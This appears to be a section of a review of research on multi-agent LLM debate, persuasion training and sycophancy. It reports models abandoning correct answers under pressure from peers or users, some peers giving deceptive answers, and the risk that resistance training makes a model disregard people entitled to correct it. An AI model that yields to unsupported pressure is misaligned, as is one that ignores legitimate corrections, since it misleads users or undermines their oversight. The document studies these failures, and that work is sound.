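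A vote before the discussion is a fair baseline, but agents can also improve their answers by revising them without peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) controlled for this with teams of ten copies of one small model. In the debates, each agent revised its answer twice after reading the other nine agents' answers. Other teams revised alone, or after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. Every team then voted.

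| Model | Questions | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Academic | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Academic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Academic | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

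Revising alone did better than debate in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used more than twice as much text. In Ministral's mathematics debates, agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time.

In other debates, agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this constructive and blame the voting for the teams' poor results. But the two rates apply to different numbers of answers:

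> change in accuracy = share wrong × correction rate − share right × abandonment rate

On the academic questions, Qwen's correction rate was 18.9% and its abandonment rate was 12.9%. At an accuracy of 60%, this gives 0.4 × 18.9 − 0.6 × 12.9, or about −0.2 points, so discussion produced no gain that the voting could have lost. The formula also supports a limited case for resistance, because an agent that is already right 90% of the time gains from discussion only if its correction rate is more than nine times its abandonment rate.

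A mixture of agreeable and stubborn agents might do better than a uniform group. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this by prompting Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B to show eight levels of agreeableness. Pairs of very agreeable agents usually did worst, and the researchers recommend mixing agreeable agents with stubborn ones.

The evidence for mixing stubborn and agreeable agents is thin. When Qwen debated Llama on commonsense questions, the best of 81 combinations was two agents prompted to be stubborn, which reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 81.0% without such prompts. Qwen alone scored 85.5%. Adding a judge to the pair raised accuracy more, to 86.5%, and the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

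Larger groups sometimes gained more. Two Qwen agents and one Llama agent reached 73.0% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found gains on yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. When the 8B version of Llama 3.1 spoke first, discussion raised its accuracy from 68% to 79% and the 70B version's from 75% to 78%. These comparisons didn't include models that revised their answers alone, so discussion with peers may not account for all of the gains. But the smaller model's final accuracy was higher than the larger model's starting accuracy, so it did more than copy the larger model's first answers.

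### Persuasion-Balanced Training

The same paper introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training, an early attempt to teach a model both to resist and to accept persuasion. It works as follows:

1. Two small models answer a trivia question separately. If the second saw the first one's answer, it would tend to copy it.
2. The models take turns as persuader and listener. The researchers generate several versions of each turn. Persuaders appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, and listeners have instructions either to agree or to resist. Each version starts its own branch of the conversation, which ends when the models agree or after four turns.
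3. Every turn gets a point if its answer is right, plus the scores of the turns that directly follow it. A turn that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to right answers later.
4. The researchers compare alternative replies to the same message and label the one with the higher score as preferred. They discard pairs that differ only in wording.
5. They balance examples of justified resistance with examples of justified acceptance, then train a model to make the preferred replies more probable than the rejected ones.

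For comparison, they trained other models on only one half of the examples. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B did on new conversations, where it had to keep a right answer in half of them and replace a wrong one in the other half.

| Training | Kept the right answer | Replaced the wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
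| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resistance-only training nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, probably because some of the trained copies refused to answer. Balanced training improved both abilities in this model, but in Llama 3.1 8B nearly all the gain was in resistance, and Mistral 7B became worse at accepting corrections (from 65.6% to 59.2%).

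Balanced training also helped in teams. When the untrained 70B model discussed trivia with the 8B model, the team's accuracy was several points lower if the larger model answered first than if the smaller one did. Answering first also made the larger model the first to read its partner's answer, and the weaker partner often persuaded it to abandon a correct answer. Balanced training of the 70B model removed most of this difference and raised the team's average accuracy from about 72% to 74%, which was still only about a point better than the 70B model alone.

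The researchers could predict 96% of a trained model's decisions to switch or keep its answer from how probable it found the two answers. How confident the messages sounded had no detectable effect. Deciding by probability is sensible for trivia, where a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. But it doesn't protect the model from false claims it already finds plausible, and it does little to help the model accept true claims it finds improbable.

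### Later attempts to train both

Later research confirmed that training a model only to resist pressure can make it ignore good evidence. In *Resist and Update* (2026), a model trained this way resisted pressure every time, even in unfamiliar wording, but responded to good evidence only 1% of the time. A method that used a reference to correct the model's answers, without training, resisted pressure 92% of the time and always updated on good evidence.

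Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether models can be trained both to resist pressure and to update on evidence. Four small models answered a question and then received either a message from a user who doubted the answer and suggested a wrong one, or a note with evidence for the right answer. Training only against pressure reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B yielded by 33 percentage points on one set of questions, but it also made the model about 50 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown evidence. Training for both goals worked better, but it failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

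Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components seem to drive both behaviours, so weakening one behaviour tends to weaken the other. This result is less encouraging than the one from Persuasion-Balanced Training, possibly because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested for balance on conversations generated the same way as their training data.

An agent should also sometimes yield without evidence. If its owner says "that's the wrong account", it should normally stop, even if the owner offers no evidence. The unsupported messages in Ma and colleagues' test always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model trained on similar examples could learn to disregard people who are entitled to correct it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses similarly one-sided examples to train a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has suggested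 a wrong answer.

Rewarding right answers in the presence of peers doesn't reliably teach vigilance either. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it produced the best overall accuracy but reduced robustness to peers.

### Prompts and system design

Prompts are the easiest remedy to add but the least reliable. The warning about manipulative advice raised success by 28 points in shopping but by less than one in coding. Wynn and colleagues told debating models that they would earn a payoff for each right answer, but the models did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more.

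Changing what each agent reads has stronger support. The simplest option is to let agents work separately and then vote, which used less compute and was usually more accurate than debate in the tests with small models. Other designs keep the discussion but restrict it. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trains a separate controller to choose which peers each model reads, and *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) has agents send advice about a particular peer's errors instead of sending their answers to everyone.

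Software can also direct an agent's attention to its peers' track records. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that small models trained to answer while seeing both their peers' records and current answers mostly ignored the records. When the reliable and unreliable peers swapped roles in the final round, the models' accuracy barely changed. The researchers therefore had the model first read only the records and write a profile of each peer, then use the profiles to weigh the new answers.

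In one test, three peers gave deceptive answers and a fourth was always right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% alone, 84% when it read the peers' answers without a record, and 98% with the two-step method. The method is therefore one of the few remedies that made an agent both resist bad peers and gain from a good one. But when the reliable peer gave a wrong answer instead, Gemini's accuracy fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted peer may later fail or come under an attacker's control, so an agent using this method would still need to check important advice, even from a peer that has always been right.
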